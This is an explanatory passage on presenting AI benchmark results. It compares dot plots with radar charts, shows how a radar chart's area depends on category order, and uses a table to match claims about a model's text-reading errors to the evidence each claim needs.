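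A dot plot shows a profile better than the radar chart many researchers use. Each category has a row, and each model has a dot in that row with a horizontal bar for the interval. The number of questions fits beside the category's name. All the scores share one scale, so readers can compare them by position. A radar chart has one spoke per category and a line joining the scores, so readers have to compare lengths that point in different directions, and there is little room for intervals.

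The shape on a radar chart can also mislead. With k spokes, its area is

area = ½ × sin(360° / k) × (sum of the products of neighbouring scores)

The area of a radar chart depends on the order of the categories as well as the scores. If a model scores 90, 90, 30 and 30 in four categories, the area is a third larger when the two high scores are next to each other than when high and low scores alternate. Doubling every score quadruples the area.

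Neither a radar chart nor a dot plot shows by itself whether a low percentage comes from a weak model or from hard questions. Adding the comparison models' average to each row of a dot plot shows which categories are hard for the other models too. The ADeLe team uses radar charts for its own profiles, but plots abilities on a common scale instead of percentages.

A statement about a model should claim no more than the evidence supports. In one image that Su and colleagues used, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. The researchers suggest that the models replaced the written word with the expected one, but they say that such examples do not establish the cause of the error or show how common it is. The table gives four statements one might make about GPT-6 Astra and the evidence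 each would require.

| Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It solved 58.0% of 1,318 text-reading questions within three tries. | Correct answer keys and marking |
| It is worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at questions like these. | An interval for the difference, and images of the same size for both models |
| Reading text in images is one of its weaknesses. | Similar results on new questions from other sources, compared with several models |
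| It misreads words because it expects a different one. | An experiment with pairs of images that differ only in whether the word is spelled as expected |
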